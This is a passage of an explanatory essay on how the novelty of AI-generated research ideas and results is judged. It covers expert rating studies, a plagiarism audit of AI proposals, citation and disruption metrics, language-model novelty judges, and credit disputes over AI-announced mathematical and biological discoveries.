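The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas also had lower final scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

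Changes to the ideas explain little of the drop. The researchers made about three changes per project in both groups. In six AI ideas, they replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money, but excluding those six didn't alter the conclusions. A better explanation is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume it will work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results. One proposal reviewer wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed significant improvements.

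That accounts for excitement and effectiveness, but the fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what had already been published. The first reviewers may have marked promising ideas as novel. In the first study, novelty ratings correlated at .72 with excitement. Or the second reviewers may have recognised more of the methods, since they had a full paper to read and spent 53 minutes on each review instead of 32. The study can't separate these explanations, but under either one, the first novelty ratings measured something besides novelty.

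Both studies used a model from 2024, and newer models may well have better ideas, so the size of the drop is dated. The weakness in the ratings probably still applies, because it comes from asking people to judge proposals without results.

### Looking for the earlier paper

A reviewer judging how novel a document seems may search for earlier work much less than one who suspects copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers that the makers of another system, The AI Scientist, had showcased.

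The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that it borrowed a significant part of its method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check every 4 and 5, and the authors confirmed such scores for 12 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach any author.

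Because the 24% comes from only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The showcased examples did no better than the new proposals, with 5 confirmed cases in 14 documents compared with 7 in 36.

One published example proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An existing paper had already done this and called the same object a weighted adjacency matrix. The original authors confirmed the match. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had not noticed it.

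Experts told to presume plagiarism could see too much of it, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi use only the corrected scores, and argue that the true rate is probably higher because their experts had limited time. A more serious gap is that nobody searched human proposals with equal suspicion. Researchers also reinvent each other's methods, so the 24% rate shows that many of these AI ideas weren't new, but not that people would have done better.

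Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to consider only papers from before April 2024, when the model's training data ended. This cutoff suits a study of copying, because the model couldn't have learned a method from a later paper. A study of whether the ideas were new to science would also have to count papers published between the cutoff and the day the model wrote its proposal.

They also tested whether programs could do the experts' job. GPT-4o wrote disguised copies of 480 papers, and two language models tried to spot the copies.

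| What the program had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 89% | 89% |
| The copy and the program's own memory | 1% | 33% |
| The copy and a search engine for papers | 51% | 69% |

GPT-4o had written the copies, which probably helped it. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, caught none of the 36 copies they received. The programs were fairly good at recognising a copy next to its source, so the hard part was finding the source. (Every test document was a copy, so the percentages don't show how often a program would accuse an original proposal.)

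Si and colleagues' agent had a similar search-based filter, which removed only about 1% of its proposals. A reference set is of little use if the search misses the right item, and the same problem could arise with a museum of 20,000 old messages.

### Unusual citations, distant texts and disruption

Researchers who study science through publication records have scored the novelty of papers without asking anyone to read them. In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues did this by looking at which journals a paper cites together. For every pair of journals, they compared the number of times papers cited both with the number expected if someone shuffled the citations at random:

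*z* = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation of the shuffled numbers

Suppose papers cite an ecology journal and a software journal together 40 times, while shuffling the citations gives an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Then *z* is −4, so the combination is unusual. Each paper gets two scores from the *z* values of all its journal pairs. The median measures how conventional its typical combination is, and the tenth percentile measures how unusual its oddest ones are. Among nearly 18 million papers, those that combined mostly conventional pairs with a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the 5% most cited.

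This is rarity scoring applied to combinations, and it fits Mednick's theory that creative people connect remote ideas. The scores agree with expert judgments, but only weakly. In 2019, Lutz Bornmann and colleagues compared such scores with the labels that biologists gave to papers they recommended on the website F1000Prime. An increase of one standard deviation in a score based on Uzzi's method went with about 7% more "new finding" labels. Another score, based on pairs of journals that nobody had cited together before, mostly failed to match the labels. The website covered only papers that some expert already admired, which may have made any relationship harder to see.

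Citation scores are a poor choice for judging the novelty of AI-written ideas. A short proposal may have no reference list, and any list it does have depends on the model's citing habits. Gupta and Pruthi found that models asked to add citations mostly named a few well-known papers, which would make even an original idea look conventional. A model rewarded for unusual combinations of references could raise its score by adding an irrelevant one.

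Text-distance measures compare embeddings of the paper with embeddings of earlier papers, so they don't rely on the reference list. As with attacks, the distance to the nearest earlier item is more informative than the average distance. But new terminology can hide an old method, as the resonance graph shows. OpenScholar searches partly by embedding, and when Gupta and Pruthi gave it the documents the experts had flagged, it found the true source for only one.

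The disruption index measures what happened after a paper appeared. It asks whether later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on, or along with it:

*D* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

Here *n*₁ is the number of later papers that cite this paper but none of its references, *n*₂ is the number that cite both, and *n*₃ is the number that cite only its references. If *n*₁ is 60 and *n*₂ and *n*₃ are both 20, then *D* = (60 − 20)/100 = .40. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite this paper but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

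Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans helped to popularise the index in 2019. They asked a small group of scholars to name papers that had disrupted or developed their fields, and the index mostly sorted those papers the same way. However, disruption isn't the same as novelty. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it gets a negative score because people cite it along with the paper it extended. The index also depends on complete records. If a database is missing a paper's references, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are both 0, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1.

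Nobody can calculate *D* for a result that came out last week, but years later *D* could be useful for checking whether ideas that experts or programs had rated as novel changed what other people did.

### Programs that judge novelty

Language models can read a proposal in seconds, so many groups now use them to judge novelty. Si and colleagues tested five such judges on telling the best quarter of ideas from the worst. Their accuracy ranged from 43% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Newer models do better, but several benchmarks from 2026 suggest their judgements still need checking.

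*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tests models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had judged. The models' reasons closely resembled the experts', but even leading models' verdicts differed significantly from the experts'. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has judged an idea correctly. *NovBench* (2026) instead grades the written assessments. According to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), it has 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews and scores each assessment for relevance, correctness, coverage and clarity. These qualities are useful in a review, but the first benchmark's results are a reason to score the verdict separately.

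Some programs that judge novelty state what they compare an idea with. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one by Shahid and colleagues that searches for related papers and ranks them by how similar they are to the idea in purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. The program then judges the idea against the ten most similar papers, using experts' judgements as examples. Comparing mechanisms measures originality better than comparing subjects does, for the same reason as with attacks.

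A more complex scoring method doesn't guarantee better agreement with experts, though. The survey reports that one automatic novelty score correlated at .384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, while GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model, reached .385. With so few ideas, either correlation could plausibly be as low as .2 or as high as .55.

The benchmarks also have validity problems. For each of 3,495 published papers, AI Idea Bench gives a system a topic and the earlier papers that inspired the published one, then checks, among other things, how well the system's idea matches the published paper. A good match shows that the system can reach an idea that experts admired, but a better idea that nobody has published would not match the paper.

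*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) studies how unstable models' novelty judgements are, using submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference as examples of high and low novelty. High-novelty papers had to be accepted, have ratings in the top 10% of their area, and draw praise for their novelty from most reviewers and criticism of it from none. Low-novelty papers had to be rejected, have ratings in the bottom 10%, and draw criticism of their novelty from most reviewers and praise for it from none.

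These rules give clear examples, but novelty and quality go together in all of them, as they did in the ICLR novelty scores from 2022 and 2023. The rules leave out the cases that are harder for a novelty judge, which are competent papers with old ideas and flawed papers with new ones. Adding altered papers, such as a strong paper rewritten to use a known method, would help.

Automated reviewers may pay too little attention to novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews focused on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts' reviews did. A laboratory that wants a novelty score should probably ask for one directly rather than infer it from a general review.

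### Old answers to open questions

These problems also arise in mathematics, even though a proof is either correct or not. A correct proof may be old, and the people who announce a new one may not be those who deserve credit for it.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of mathematical problems left behind by Paul Erdős and records which are open. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the announcement.

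The solutions could be correct, but they weren't new, and the credit belonged to the mathematicians who had published them. The mistake was to treat a list of what one well-informed person knew as a record of everything mathematicians had proved. The work was still useful because GPT-5 had found the relevant earlier papers, which Gupta and Pruthi's programs often failed to do. Running the same kind of search before an announcement would make a reference set more complete.

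According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, OpenAI and the company Harmonic said in January 2026 that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, but some mathematicians said the result resembled earlier human work. A proof that resembles an earlier one may or may not add anything to it, so mathematicians need a rule for when two proofs are the same, much as testers need one for attacks.

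A new result may also disappoint people who hoped for new ideas. Erdős's unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model answered it with a counterexample to what Erdős had expected. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer mathematically. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thought AI systems had an advantage because they can try all the known methods and keep going for longer. A single novelty score would obscure the difference between a new result and a new method.

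### Discoveries that were sitting in a drawer

The Erdős solutions had at least been published. In September 2026, Anthropic announced *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* and said that the model had worked with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a system of repeated DNA sequences in bacteria that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Anthropic's agents had found an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses.

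Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told journalists that he had found a viral DNA pattern before Claude did. CNN quotes him as calling Claude's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his claim that his doctoral work had described the pattern. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

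A search of published papers could not have found a description that existed only in Copenhagen. If Mestre is right about the match, the finding wasn't new in history, regardless of what Claude had seen. Whether it was new to Claude depends on the model's training data and on what the agents could read. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't access them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, whoever wrote the instructions would deserve some of the credit for the idea.

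A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that their solutions can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the effort on 1 September and announced the result a week later. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on a related approach with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding model.

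According to Scientific American, Buckmaster asked whether the new model had had access to his prompts. An OpenAI researcher told him it hadn't but, Buckmaster alleges, wouldn't say whether its training involved user data. Smithsonian Magazine later quoted a denial that his prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system in any way, including through training. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's page credits the two men for concurrent work and offers to recognise their priority in a joint announcement.

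Anyone with the right software can check a model's proof, but outsiders can't check what the model was trained on, just as they can't with an attacker model. The stakes are higher in science because credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, and researchers may stop using these tools if they fear losing that credit.

A scientist who wants to protect an unpublished finding could publish a digital fingerprint of the manuscript, a short code that reveals nothing about its contents but changes if anyone alters a single letter. The scientist could later prove that the text existed by the date the fingerprint was published. This would help settle who made the discovery first, though not whether the second discoverer had seen the work.

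### A proof that passed and a credit list that did not

In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee withheld the proof from the public while it reviewed whether the proof was correct and credited others fairly.

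The program Lean had already checked every step, so the committee concentrated on what the steps proved. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question for the physicists was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described checking that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

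Psychologists would call this a question of validity. Lean is extremely reliable at checking proofs, but it will always accept a correct proof, even of a theorem other than the intended one.

The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A mathematician can check whether a theorem is new by looking for an earlier proof of it, and that search would have caught the Erdős mistake. Working out who deserves credit also requires looking for earlier versions of each important step, which may be in papers about something else. The committee's statement doesn't name the missing work, so readers can't tell from it how much of the construction was OpenAI's own.

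### When success takes years

Testers can find out whether an attack works by sending it to the target, but scientists may have to wait much longer to learn whether a discovery is useful. Anthropic doesn't know what its enzyme system does, so it could be a new tool for medicine or a curiosity. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012. An originality score with an effectiveness gate works well for attacks but would have excluded CRISPR for 25 years. For discoveries, it makes more sense to record novelty at once and leave the effectiveness score blank until there is evidence.

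The importance of a correct proof may take time to settle. Scientific American reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it, but not in the form many experts have in mind. The proof relies on adding an outside force to the fluid, and it isn't clear whether anyone can extend it to a fluid without one.

Variety also has a different value in research. The museum has to repair every fault, so an attacker that finds four kinds of fault is more useful than one that finds the most ingenious version of a single kind. A laboratory can tolerate 199 dull ideas if the other one is a major discovery, so it should care more about the best idea than about the average or the spread. Variety still helps it find that idea, because 200 versions of one idea will probably fail together. AI-written proposals may have too little variety. Gupta and Pruthi found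 that the titles of AI proposals had only about three quarters of the embedding spread of human paper titles on the same topics.

Someone has to find the good ideas among the many that an AI generates. Si and colleagues' agent produced about 200 distinct ideas per topic. At 103 hours each, carrying them all out would take about 20,600 hours, or ten years of full-time work by one person. AI agents can now run many computing experiments far more cheaply, but growing cells or testing a drug still takes time. A laboratory that can't try everything has to choose by ratings, and reviewers in Si and colleagues' study agreed on which ideas were best only slightly more often than chance.

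Being second is also a bigger disadvantage in science than in security testing. If the museum's attacker rediscovers a trick from an old forum post and it still works, the museum has learned about a fault it needs to repair. A mathematician who rediscovers a theorem from an old journal usually has nothing new to publish.
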